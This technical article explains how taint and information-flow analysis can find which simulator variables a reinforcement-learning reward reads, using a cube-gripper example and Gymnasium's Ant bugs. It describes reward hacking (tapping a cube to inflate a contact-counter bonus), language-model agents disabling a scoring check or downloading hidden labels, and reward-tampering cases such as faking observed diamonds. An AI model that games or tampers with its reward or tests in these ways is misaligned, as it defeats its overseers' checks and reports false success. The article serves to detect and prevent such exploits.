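# Tracing which simulator variables a reward function reads: taint and information-flow analysis of reward code

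## What does it mean to ask which variables a reward function reads?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The policy is the part that chooses the actions, and the reward is a number that scores the outcome of each one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. In robotics, most of the trial and error takes place in a simulator, a program that models the robot and its surroundings and computes how they move. The reward function computes the reward from the simulator's state. It is usually ordinary code with access to everything in the simulator, including quantities that the policy never receives and quantities that the policy's actions can change. Taint analysis and information-flow analysis are methods for finding out which of those quantities can reach the reward.

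The policy and the simulator work in a loop. At each step, the policy receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and outputs an action. The simulator applies the action, advances the physics by a fraction of a second, and returns the next observation and a reward. An episode is one run of this loop, from a reset to a time limit or an early end. Gymnasium, an open-source Python library whose interface many simulators follow, puts this exchange in a single call, `env.step(action)`. In the worked example in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, a cart must keep a pole upright. The call returns an observation of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), a reward of +1 for each step the pole stays up, two flags that mark the end of the episode, and a dictionary of extra information.

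Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward it can expect over an episode. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, write this total as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, r_t for the reward at step t, T for the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, for a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Only the numbers r_t enter the formula. An engineer who watches the total rise during training cannot tell from the total which variables produced it. For that one has to look at the code, and the code is normally there to look at: reinforcement-learning methods treat the reward function as a black box, as *Reward Machines* (2020) observes, even though in most applications users had to program it themselves.

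### What the policy receives and what the reward can reach

The observation and the reward can draw on different information. In Gymnasium's tutorial *Create a Custom Environment*, the `step()` method computes the reward from positions stored in the simulator object, and a separate function selects what the policy receives. The tutorial also puts the distance between agent and target into a dictionary of extra information, and Gymnasium warns that the learning algorithm should not use this dictionary. The environment's designer therefore has to choose what goes into the observation, while the reward code can read the whole object by default.

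Privileged state means exact simulator values that the reward can read but the policy cannot observe. Designers often use it deliberately. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) say that dense rewards, which score progress as well as completion, usually require privileged state that only a simulator can supply. They tried to avoid this by training a model to rank situations from two camera images and a text description of the goal. The model ranked over 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalised scale. It did worse on larger differences, partly because it could not identify the exact frame in which an object slipped from the gripper, which code can do by reading the object's position.

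Standard benchmarks also have rewards that read variables missing from the observation. In Gymnasium's *Ant*, a four-legged robot learns to walk forward, and the reward increases with its torso's displacement along the x-axis. The default observation leaves out the torso's x- and y-coordinates but includes its forward velocity, which gives the policy a good indication of what earns the reward. The variables that the reward reads also changed between versions of *Ant*. Version 4 left contact forces out of the reward unless the user asked for them, whereas version 5 always includes a cost for them.

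A reward function on a physical robot has no exact state to read. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a robot learns to move a ball into a goal, and the reward is computed from the robot's on-board estimates of the ball's position. The reward counts progress only while the robot tracks the ball continuously, because losing track of the ball and finding it again would otherwise look like sudden movement. The estimates also produce false goal crossings, so the researchers evaluated physical crossings separately from the training reward.

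### A gripper, a cube and a counter

Suppose a gripper must move a cube to a goal. The policy receives a camera image. The simulator object, `env`, stores the cube's exact position in `env.cube` and the goal's position in `env.goal`, and it adds 1 to `env.touches` each time the gripper makes contact with the cube. A reset sets `env.touches` to 0 and `env.last_d` to the starting distance.

```python
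def reward(env):
    d = dist(env.cube, env.goal)
    progress = env.last_d - d
    env.last_d = d
    bonus = 0
    if env.touches >= 3:
        bonus = 1
    return progress + bonus
```

The first half of the function rewards the policy for each metre the cube gets closer to the goal. The second half adds 1 to the reward on every step once the gripper has touched the cube three times, which a designer might include to encourage the policy to handle the cube at all.

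Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps with no discount, and the cube starts 0.5 m from the goal. Each step's progress term subtracts the distance that the next step's term adds back, so the terms sum to the starting distance minus the final distance. An honest delivery, with one grasp and no drop, leaves the counter at 1 and ends at distance 0 at best, so it earns at most 0.5.

A gripper that taps the cube once in each of the first three steps, letting go each time, and then keeps still brings the counter to 3 on step 3. The counter never goes down, so the bonus arrives on steps 3 to 100. The episode earns 98 with the cube still where it started, which is 196 times what the delivery earns. If the third tap comes on step k, the bonus adds up to 101 − k, so even a third tap on the last step earns 1, twice as much as the delivery. A discount of γ = 0.99 lowers the 98 to about 61. The highest score,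 98.5, goes to a policy that taps three times and then delivers the cube, so delivering the cube still raises the score, but only by 0.5. A delivery with two drops also scores higher than one with none, because the gripper grasps the cube three times.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the same failure in a soccer-playing agent, which might learn to touch and release the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win if it is rewarded for making contact. The standard remedy comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traced well-known bugs of this sort to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after the step and Φ is any function that assigns a number to a state. The progress term has this form, with γ = 1 and Φ equal to minus the distance,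 so it gives zero total reward when the cube moves towards the goal and back again. The touch bonus lacks this form because it gives 1 even when the state stays the same, where the form with γ = 1 would give zero.

The read set of a reward function is the set of variables whose values it may use, directly or through other code. Here it contains four variables, which have different roles.

| Variable | What it holds | What changes it | Its part in the reward |
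|---|---|---|---|
| `env.cube` | The cube's exact position | The physics, including pushes from the gripper | Privileged state |
| `env.goal` | The target position | The simulator, at reset | Task input |
| `env.last_d` | The distance at the previous step | The reward function, on every call | State that the reward keeps for itself |
| `env.touches` | The number of contacts so far | The simulator, whenever the gripper makes contact | A counter the policy can push up |

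An agent-writable variable is one whose value the agent's actions can change. `env.cube` is both privileged and agent-writable, and it has to be agent-writable because the task is to move the cube. `env.touches` is also agent-writable, but raising it does not help deliver the cube. The camera image does not show the count, but the policy can still raise it by tapping repeatedly, which requires no memory.

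The function overwrites `env.last_d` on every call, so a second call within the same step returns a progress of 0. If a logging tool calls `reward(env)` before the training code does, the training code gets no progress reward, even though the formula and the cube's movement haven't changed.

### Reads in published reward code

ManiSkill, an open-source collection of simulated robot tasks, includes a task similar to the example. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the reward function receives the observation and the action as arguments but uses neither. It reads the exact positions of the cube, the gripper and the goal from the simulator object, along with the joint velocities. The observation contains the cube's pose only in modes that include "state". In the camera modes, the policy has to infer the position from the images. The function also reads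 `info["is_grasped"]`, which is computed by a grasp test in the robot's own class, so the full read set includes variables read by code outside the reward function.

None of this is a defect in itself. Marangola and colleagues trained a cube-lifting policy in ManiSkill on camera images and 15 readings from the arm and gripper. During training, a second network that estimates future reward had access to the simulator's exact state, but the policy did not. The policy succeeded in all 20 trials on a real arm.

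The reward functions in *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, part of a robot-learning framework for Nvidia's simulator, take the entire environment object as an argument. They use it to access the scene, the contact sensors and the components that manage commands, actions and episode termination. For example, `action_rate_l2` lists only `env` in its signature but reads the current and previous actions. Finding out which variables such a function reads requires following its code, because the argument list doesn't show them.

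Language models now write reward functions too, and their prompts can allow or encourage code that reads many variables. The prompt in *RF-Agent* (2026) restricts the reward code's inputs to attributes of the environment class, which rules out invented variables but allows any attribute that exists. *MLREF* (2026) has the model list the available state variables before it writes any code and asks it to "include as many variables as possible". Both prompts would allow a contact counter like `env.touches`.

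### Labels, sources and sinks

Taint analysis finds out what reaches a reward by labeling values and following the labels. A taint label records which source a value came from. The source is the variable where the label starts, and the sink is where the analysis checks which labels have arrived, here the number that the reward function returns. Propagation rules determine how labels pass from one value to another along the way. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, give the usual rule that the result of an operation on two values is tainted if either value is. If each source has its own label, the result carries the labels of both values. The technique comes from computer security, where analysts use it to detect, for example, whether network input can take control of a running program.

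Taint analysis gives each of the four variables in the cube example its own label and tracks the labels through the function line by line. The distance `d` gets the labels of `env.cube` and `env.goal`, and `progress` gets those two plus the label of `env.last_d`. The next line stores `d` in `env.last_d`, which carries the cube's label into the following step. At the end, `progress + bonus` has three labels but lacks the one for `env.touches`. `bonus` is always one of the constants 0 and 1, and `env.touches` affects it only by deciding which branch runs, so a rule for arithmetic alone gives it no label. Yet the reward does depend on `env.touches`, since changing it from 2 to 3 with everything else fixed raises the reward by 1. Schwartz and colleagues call this kind of error undertainting. Here it would hide the one variable responsible for the 98 points.

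Static analysis follows labels through the program text without running it, and can account for every branch, including those no episode has reached. Dynamic tracking attaches labels to actual values while the program runs, so it covers only what happened in that run. The two methods can give different answers for `base_height_l2`, Isaac Lab's penalty for wrong body height. This function compares the robot's height with a target and, if the user has configured a ray sensor for rough terrain, adjusts the target with the sensor's readings. Static analysis lists the sensor as a possible read, but dynamic tracking of a training run on flat ground with no sensor configured does not.

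Language-model agents, which write code or operate software, get their reward from scoring code, meaning the tests, scripts or judges that examine the results of their work. Scoring code is the counterpart of a reward function, with files in place of variables, so a test that reads a file the agent can edit is much like a reward that reads `env.touches`. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) applies taint analysis to a task's files before any agent runs, then uses events the infrastructure records during the run to establish what the agent did. It keeps the two findings separate because a task can leave a path to the reward open without a particular agent taking it. Likewise, the reward code in the cube example allows the three taps even in an episode where the gripper picks up the cube once and carries it to the goal.

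## When exactly does a reward depend on a variable?

The statement that a reward function "uses" a variable may mean that the code reads it, that the reward's value depends on it, or that the agent can change the reward through it, perhaps over many steps. Each claim needs different evidence. All three hold for `env.touches` in the cube example, but published environments also contain variables the code reads that have no effect on the reward, and variables that affect the reward but can't be changed by any action.

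### Noninterference

The exact definition of dependence comes from computer security. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) define noninterference between two groups of users of a computer system: nothing the first group does with its commands changes what the second group sees. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, use a version for single programs. Each variable is either secret or public, and a program satisfies noninterference if any two starting memories that agree on the public variables lead to the same output. They point out that the same condition also covers integrity, which means keeping untrusted data from reaching something important.

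For a reward function R and a variable x, treat x as the secret, every other variable as public, and the reward as the output. R is independent of x if

$$R(s) = R(s') \quad \text{for all states } s, s' \text{ that differ only in } x$$

and R depends on x if at least one such pair of states gives different rewards. If the reward code draws random numbers, both evaluations have to use the same draws.

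In the cube example, suppose two states have the same cube, goal and previous distance, and differ only in `env.touches`. Raising the count from 0 to 1 leaves the reward unchanged, because both values are below the threshold of 3. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds 1, which is enough to show that the reward depends on `env.touches`, however many other comparisons show no change. The counts from 0 to 5 form 15 pairs, 6 of which give equal rewards. An engineer who tried only those 6 would wrongly conclude that the counter did not matter. Re-running a reward function with changed inputs can therefore reveal a dependence but can seldom rule one out.

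The condition covers every state that the program could receive, including states the simulator never produces, such as one with three touches and a gripper that has never moved. Dependence in this sense is therefore a property of the reward function alone, and the simulator's behaviour matters only for determining what the agent can change.

The answer also depends on whether the output is a single step's reward or the episode's total. The rewards at steps 50 and 51 both depend on the cube's position at step 50, but with no discount the progress terms cancel in the sum, so the total does not depend on that position.

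### Why no algorithm gets every case right

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every reward function and every variable, whether the reward depends on the variable. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Dependence on `env.touches` is a property of this kind, whereas a text search can check whether the characters `env.touches` occur in a file.

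A small example shows the source of the difficulty. Let P be any program, and let `halts_within(P, n)` run P for at most n instructions and return whether it finished.

```python
def reward(env):
    if halts_within(P, env.steps):
        return env.touches
    return 0
```

This function always returns a number. If P finishes after, say, a million instructions, the reward depends on `env.touches` in every state where `env.steps` is at least a million. If P runs forever, the reward is always 0, so it depends on nothing. An algorithm that could decide dependence for all reward functions could therefore decide, for every P, whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. For the same reason, no algorithm can always tell whether the line that reads `env.touches` will ever run.

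Strictly, the argument assumes that `env.steps` can grow without limit, but a real computer has finite memory. Goguen and Meseguer make the same assumption in their model and call it a "convenient fiction". A program could in principle try every state of a finite machine, but the cube's three 64-bit coordinates alone have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations, too many to try.

A person or a tool can still settle particular cases, and the cube reward is an easy one. But a general tool must get some cases wrong, and its designers choose whether it misses real dependences or reports false ones. An analysis is sound if it misses no real dependence, even if it reports some false ones, and precise if it reports few false ones. A tool that listed every simulator variable as a dependence would be sound but too imprecise to be useful.

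Sound tools usually over-approximate, which means that they report every variable that might affect the reward as far as they can tell. Goguen and Meseguer describe how this goes wrong. Information-flow techniques typically record that one variable may flow to another, then chain the records together, and so produce many cases that cannot occur. Here is one:

```python
tmp = env.touches
log(tmp)
tmp = dist(env.cube, env.goal)
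return -tmp
```

An analysis that ignores the order of the lines records a flow from `env.touches` to `tmp` and another from `tmp` to the reward, so it reports that the reward depends on `env.touches`. This is false, because the reward is always the negative distance. The mistake is an error of precision, and an engineer has to spend time checking it.

A tool that follows only assignments and arithmetic makes the opposite error, a failure of soundness called undertainting, because it misses what the touch bonus depends on through a branch. This error is more dangerous here because the engineer has no reason to look further. Schoepe and colleagues observe that developers of practical taint trackers accept it deliberately, since following branches is hard in feature-rich languages and ignoring them makes the tools light enough to use.

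Such a tool isn't guaranteed to be precise either. Schoepe and colleagues formalise the condition that these trackers enforce and show that it neither implies noninterference nor follows from it. Suppose a reward function returns `env.touches` when that count is 0 and the constant 0 otherwise. It always returns 0, so it depends on nothing. When the count is 0, a tracker still labels the result with `env.touches`, because the code copied the value.

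### Reads without effect in Ant

For years, the code for the "healthy" bonus in Gymnasium's *Ant* environment read state variables that had no effect on the bonus. According to the version 4 documentation, the ant receives this bonus, 1 by default, on every step on which it is healthy, meaning that all its state values are finite and its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 m high. But the code added the bonus on every step, healthy or not, which Gymnasium lists among the bugs fixed in version 5.

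The cause is a single "or". The blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) reproduces the code of Hopper, a one-legged robot from the same family of environments, where the line reads:

```python
float(self.is_healthy or self._terminate_when_unhealthy) * self._healthy_reward
```

Ant's code before version 5 has the same form. The setting `terminate_when_unhealthy`, on by default, ends the episode when the robot becomes unhealthy. With the setting on, the expression in brackets is always true. Python still evaluates `is_healthy` first, reading the robot's positions and velocities on every step, but the result doesn't affect the bonus. If the setting is off, the bonus depends on the robot's health.

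MushroomRL, another reinforcement-learning library, has its own version of Ant, in which the line joins the same two conditions with "and" (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*). The table gives the bonus in each case for the default weight of 1.

| Episode ends when unhealthy | Robot's state | Gymnasium before version 5 ("or") | MushroomRL ("and") | Gymnasium version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
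| Yes (default) | Healthy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes (default) | Unhealthy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | Unhealthy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the default setting, MushroomRL's bonus depends on the robot's health and the old Gymnasium bonus does not. Turning the setting off reverses this. The two lines of code contain the same variables, so listing those variables would not show the difference.

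The bug added at most one bonus per episode, because the episode ends on the first unhealthy step. A robot that falls on step 200 collects 200 in bonuses under the old code and 199 under the new. The difference is 5 in *Humanoid*, a two-legged robot whose default bonus is 5 and which had the same bug, according to the Farama Foundation. Yet the Foundation reported in its announcement of version 5 that the fix made learning faster. The final step can also matter directly to an algorithm. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a training method in which a recovery controller can intervene, uses the reward on the terminating step to estimate the value of a failure, and on Ant that reward still included the bonus of 1.

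The contact cost went wrong in a different way. Ant's reward subtracts this penalty for large contact forces, which is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared forces, each first clipped to between −1 and 1. In the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, pratikac reported that the last 84 of the 111 numbers in the observation were always zero. Those numbers are the contact forces, and some of them should be nonzero when the robot is standing on the ground. The problem appeared with version 2.0 of MuJoCo, the physics engine that runs the simulation.

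Other users also found that the contact forces were zero. JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million steps with random actions and never saw a nonzero force. A million steps with MuJoCo 1.5 produced many forces across the full range from −1 to 1, so random actions were enough to produce contact and the newer setup was at fault.

By the definition above, the reward function always depended on the contact forces. Changing one force from 0 to 1 by hand would have lowered the reward by 0.0005. But no action could cause that change, because the simulator never filled in the values. An analysis of the reward code would correctly have listed the forces, but an engineer could not have learned from that code that the penalty was always zero. The penalty could have been at most 0.039 per step, if all 78 forces on the robot's own parts reached the limit. Still, two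 people who ran the same reward code with different versions of MuJoCo trained on different rewards, and a reply on the GitHub page advised against comparing their results.

### Why a zero gradient does not prove independence

The gradient measures how fast the reward changes as a variable changes, and many machine-learning libraries compute it automatically. A nonzero gradient shows that the reward depends on the variable, apart from rounding errors. A zero gradient does not prove that the reward is independent of the variable. For example, if one treats the count as a real number, the touch bonus is 0 below 3 and 1 from 3 upwards, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at 3, where it is undefined. A function is constant over an interval if it is differentiable with zero gradient throughout, but the touch bonus is not differentiable at 3, where all of its change occurs.

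Thresholds of this kind are common in reward code. In Ant version 5, the robot loses its bonus of 1 when its torso height falls from 0.21 m to 0.19 m, yet the gradient with respect to height is zero at both heights. Clipping has a similar effect. A contact force of 5 is clipped to 1, as are slightly larger or smaller forces, so the gradient there is zero, but reducing the force to 0.5 would cut that part of the penalty to a quarter.

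A reward can depend on a variable even where its gradient with respect to that variable is zero. In *SafeExplorer*'s experiments with the Go1, a four-legged robot, the per-step reward cannot fall below zero. When its terms sum to less than zero, the gradient with respect to every variable is zero, including variables that would make the reward positive if they changed enough.

A smooth reward can also have a zero gradient at a single point. Ant's control cost is 0.5 times the sum of the squared torques, so its gradient is zero when the robot applies no torque, but applying a torque of 1 at one joint raises the control cost from 0 to 0.5.

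### From the agent's actions to the reward

The agent influences the reward through x if its actions can change x and that change can alter the reward. Put exactly, there must be a state s that some sequence of actions reaches, and a value v that x would have had at the same step after a different sequence from the same start, such that

$$R(s) \neq R(s[x := v])$$

where s[x := v] means the state s with x set to v and everything else unchanged. The requirement that both values belong to the same step keeps out variables such as a clock, which change over an episode whatever the agent does.

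In the cube example, the agent reaches a state with three touches by tapping on steps 1 to 3. If it had kept still, the count at step 3 would have been 0. Changing the count from 3 to 0 in the state it reached lowers the reward by 1, so the agent influences the reward through `env.touches`. An analysis that looked only one step ahead from a reset would miss this influence, because the first two taps don't affect the reward.

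The definition links actions to x and x to the reward, but both links can hold separately without satisfying it. If the episode lasted only two steps, the agent could raise the count to 2, and the reward function would still depend on the count, but the agent could not reach the threshold. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this in their setting by not assuming that interference passes along a chain.

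A simple way to check for influence is to draw an arrow from each variable to every variable it may affect, then look for a path from the actions to the reward. If no arrows are missing and there is no path, the agent has no influence on the reward. The two-step episode has a path, but a path shows only that influence is possible.

Goguen and Meseguer's original definition already covers many steps. They model a system as a machine that changes state with each command from a user, and let w stand for any sequence of commands. A group of users G does not interfere with a user u if

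$$[[w]]_u = [[P_G(w)]]_u \quad \text{for every } w$$

where the double brackets give what u sees after the sequence, and P_G(w) is the same sequence with all of G's commands removed. To fit a simulator to this model, split each step into two commands: the agent sets the motors, then the simulator advances the physics. If G is the agent and u is whoever receives the reward, the condition requires the reward to be the same as if the agent had never acted. Any useful reward function violates it, since the agent has to be able to earn reward by doing the task. What matters in practice is which variables the influence may pass through, so a designer needs to apply the condition to chosen paths.

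Noninterference can also cover only some of the commands. Goguen and Meseguer's example uses the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file. If these commands do not interfere with a user, they cannot change what that user reads from the file. For a language-model agent, the user would be the scoring code, and the file could be a list of expected answers.

A variable can also affect the total reward by ending the episode. In the old version of Ant, the torso's height had no effect on the reward for any step, because the robot received the bonus regardless. But a fall ended the episode, so a robot that fell on step 200 collected 200 in bonuses, while one that stayed up for the full 1,000 steps collected 1,000. The total therefore depends on the test that ends an episode as well as on the reward function, and an analysis that covers only the reward function will miss that dependence.

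| Variable | Code reads it | Step's reward depends on it | Agent can change the reward through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `env.touches`, 100-step episode | Yes | Yes | Yes, from step 3 |
| `env.touches`, 2-step episode | Yes | Yes | No, the count stops at 2 |
| `env.goal` | Yes | Yes | No, only a reset changes it |
| Ant's contact forces, when always zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ant's torso height, version 4 defaults | Yes | No | Only by ending the episode |

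## Which reads are a problem, if the agent is meant to affect its reward?

Full noninterference between the agent and its reward would rule out every useful reward function, so the designer has to choose which paths of influence to permit. In the cube example, the designer wants to allow influence through `env.cube` and forbid it through `env.touches`. Computer security has a notation for such rules and a standard way of making exceptions to them.

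### Ordering labels in a lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, attached a security class to every file or variable. An arrow between two classes, A → B, means that the rules permit information in class A to flow into class B. The symbol ⊕ gives the class of a result, so a value computed from one input of class A and one of class B has class A ⊕ B. A program may store a value computed from a₁, …, aₙ in a variable b with a fixed class only if

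$$\text{class}(a_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \text{class}(a_n) \rightarrow \text{class}(b)$$

Denning showed that a few consistency requirements make the classes a lattice, an ordered set in which any two classes A and B have a smallest class above both, written A ⊕ B, and a largest class below both. For example, in a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, each class is a subset of these three types, and information may flow only into an object whose class includes every type in the information's class. A summary that draws on medical and financial records may not go into a file marked only as financial.

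Variable names can take the place of the three properties. In the cube example, the returned value has the class {cube, goal, last_d, touches}. Suppose the designer fixes the reward's class as {cube, goal, last_d}. The check fails because the reward's class lacks `touches`. If the designer deletes the touch bonus, the check succeeds.

These labels record which variables the reward read, but nothing about the agent. If the label started at the agent's action instead, the cube's position and the contact count would both carry it, and Denning's order could not separate them. The order is transitive, because otherwise a program could do in two steps what the rules forbid in one. So if the agent's class may flow into the cube's class, and the cube's class into the reward's, then the agent's class may flow into the reward's by any route, including through the contact counter.

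### Integrity levels

Many of Denning's examples protect secrets, but the worry about `env.touches` is that the agent can manipulate it. Security researchers call protection against this kind of problem integrity. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which K. J. Biba wrote for a US Air Force project, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many people need to read it, but very few should be able to change it, because emergency logistics planning depends on it. A single level cannot express both requirements, so the report proposes integrity levels for both programs and data, in addition to secrecy levels.

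The report compares several rules, and the table applies four of them to the cube example. In this example, the reward function is a high-integrity program, and everything the agent can influence is low-integrity data.

| Rule | What it requires | Result for the cube reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | A program may read only data at its own level or above, and change only data at its own level or below | The reward function may read neither `env.cube` nor `env.touches` |
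| Low-water mark | A program may read anything, but its level falls to the lowest level it has read | The reward function becomes low-integrity on its first line |
| Ring | A program may read anything, but may change only data at its own level or below | The agent cannot overwrite the reward directly, but both reads pass |
| Corruption level | Nothing; the system records the lowest level that could have affected each item | The record shows that the agent can affect the reward |

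The low-water mark comes with a proof that information cannot gain integrity by passing between programs, however many read and rewrite it. This helps catch indirect manipulation, but none of the four rules treats the cube and the counter differently. The agent can influence both, so both have the same level.

### Endorsement

Endorsement is an explicit decision that a value influenced by an untrusted party may affect trusted data. Li, Mao and Zdancewic explain in *Information Integrity Policies* that without it, a program that reads data from the internet could not use any of it for a trusted purpose, even after checking a digital signature. Their example function takes a number that anyone could have written, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and endorses the result. Without the endorsement, the compiler rejects the function.

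We can write the rule for the cube with the same device. Suppose `endorse` returns the value of its first argument unchanged but without the agent's label, and its second argument records the reason for removing the label.

```python
def reward(env):
    d = endorse(dist(env.cube, env.goal),
                "moving the cube is the task")
    progress = env.last_d - d
    env.last_d = d
    bonus = 0
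    if env.touches >= 3:
        bonus = 1
    return progress + bonus
```

The goal's position never had the agent's label, because only a reset changes it. The distance loses the label on the first line, so `progress` and `env.last_d` don't carry it either. The contact count keeps its label, and a checker that follows branches passes it on to `bonus` and rejects the return value. The agent's actions are now allowed to affect the reward through the cube but not through the contact count. A designer who wanted to keep the bonus would have to endorse the count and write down a reason.

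Endorsing the distance inside the reward function is safer than declaring the whole variable `env.cube` trusted, because the cube's position keeps its label everywhere else. Suppose the simulator also kept `env.lifts`, a count of how often the cube has risen above the table, computed only from the cube's height. If `env.cube` were trusted, `env.lifts` would come entirely from trusted data, and a reward for lifts would pass the check. The gripper could then raise the count by lifting and dropping the cube repeatedly.

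An endorsement can also depend on a check. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes a server that holds new data until an embargo time. The server compares the embargo time with a time the user supplies, so a user can get the data early by supplying a false time. If the designers are willing to let users choose any past time, the program can check that the supplied time is in the past and then endorse it.

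In the cube example, suppose that squeezing the cube's edge exploits an error in the contact physics and throws the cube across the table. The designer could endorse a new distance only if it differs from the last one by at most 5 cm, which is farther than the gripper can carry the cube in one step. The agent still influences the distance, but the limit is a constant that it cannot change.

### Privileged state and the flow back to the policy

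Whether the agent can change a value is a separate question from whether the policy may see it. Askarov and Myers use labels that combine "public" or "secret" with "trusted" or "untrusted". In the cube example, the camera image is public and untrusted, because the gripper can move in front of the lens. `env.goal` is secret and trusted, while `env.cube` and `env.touches` are secret and untrusted. The reward check uses the trust half of the label. The secrecy half needs its own check where the simulator builds the observation.

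Reward functions in simulation routinely read secret values, which is harmless unless someone needs to compute the same reward elsewhere. A team that wants to continue training on hardware must either add a sensor, such as an overhead camera that tracks the cube, or estimate the values and accept errors like the ball-moving robot's false goal crossings. Alternatively, the team can finish training in simulation and deploy only the policy, which needs no reward.

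The policy may also be unable to predict a reward that depends on hidden state. Suppose the goal is on the left in half of the episodes and on the right in the other half, the image does not show it, and a correct choice earns 1. The best possible policy earns 0.5 on average, whereas a policy that could see the goal would earn 1. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a variable as having value of information if also observing it would raise the highest expected reward that any policy can reach. The definition covers variables that the decision does not affect, such as the goal. For each hidden variable in the read set, the designer can ask whether the best policy would do better if it could see that variable.

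Ant's forward reward reads the torso's x-coordinate, which is hidden from the policy, but this is a mild case because the policy observes the torso's forward velocity. Gymnasium defines the reward as the torso's displacement during the step divided by the step's duration, 0.05 s by default, so moving 5 cm forward in a step earns 1 whether the robot is at the start or 100 m away. Gymnasium leaves the coordinate out of the observation to encourage behaviour that does not depend on position.

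A hidden value can also reach the policy through the reward, because some policies with memory receive the previous reward as part of their observation. The cube example's progress terms add up to the starting distance minus the current distance. If every episode starts with the cube 0.5 m from the goal, a policy that has received progress rewards of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 can work out that the cube is now exactly 0.44 m away, which it could not learn from a camera image. The policy may come to rely on this number and then fail on a real arm, where it receives no reward.

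Variables can also reach the policy through the dictionary of extra information. Ant's dictionary always contains the torso's x- and y-coordinates, even when the observation does not. If a developer's code copies the whole dictionary into the observation, the policy receives the coordinates.

Analyzing the reward function alone finds neither leak, because both end at the observation. To find them, the analysis has to label the privileged variables as sources and treat the observation as a second sink. The second network in the ManiSkill cube-lifting experiment, which estimated future reward from the simulator's exact state, would pass this check because its inputs never entered the policy's observation.

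Flows in both directions also occur in scoring code for language-model agents. Zheng and colleagues describe one run in which executable content in the agent's submission disabled a trusted check, and another in which the agent downloaded hidden labels and derived its answers from them.

### The incentive to control a variable

AI safety researchers have reached a similar distinction by studying causality. Everitt, Carey and colleagues represent a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with no loops whose nodes are the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables. An arrow into a reward or an ordinary variable represents a cause, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In their example, an algorithm chooses posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The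 designers want the algorithm to earn clicks through the direct path, not by manipulating opinions. The cube example has the same structure, with the counter in place of the opinions.

The paper defines an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether an agent can influence its reward through a variable X. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, in which X takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything X does not affect stays as it was under the baseline decision. Any change in the total reward then comes through X alone. The table shows this comparison for an undiscounted 100-step episode, with an honest delivery as the baseline and three taps as the alternative.

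| Values taken from the tapping episode | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Only `env.touches` | 98.5 |
| Only `env.cube` | 0 |
| Both | 98 |

Tapping gains 98 through the counter and loses 0.5 through the cube, so its whole advantage comes through the variable that the designer would not endorse.

Another test needs only the graph. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains that influencing X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. As with influence, a path shows only that an incentive is possible. In the two-step version of the cube episode, the graph contains the path through the counter, but the agent has no reason to tap.

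A dependency analysis can supply the arrows for this test. The read set gives the arrows into the reward, and the simulator's code gives the arrows from actions to variables.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the same idea to change the training objective. The method computes an action's effect only along paths that avoid the variable the agent should not control, which is called "delicate". Other variables behave as they would have under a baseline action. If the baseline gripper keeps still, the count stays at 0, so tapping earns nothing and a delivery earns 0.5. Here the designer could get the same result by deleting the bonus. The results would differ if a conveyor belt also pushed cubes against the gripper, because the path-specific objective would still give the agent a bonus for contacts that would have happened anyway. The method needs a causal model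 good enough to simulate the baseline, which a physics simulator may provide.

An incentive does not show what a particular policy has learned. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentive (whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable) from intention (why the agent chose its policy). A policy that never tapped three times during training may actually deliver the cube, even if the incentive to tap is large.

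### Tampering with what the reward function reads

In the cube example, the count is accurate because the gripper does touch the cube three times. The fault is in rewarding those touches. The paper on reward tampering describes a different problem, in which the agent makes the reward function's inputs inaccurate. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

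A small grid world illustrates the problem. The agent earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its four-square view of a goal area. It can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to one square of that view, as if it had taped a picture to the camera lens. It earns the most by filling all four squares with fakes and then visiting the goal area. In the diagram, the harmful path runs from the action to the relationship between the world and the observation, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

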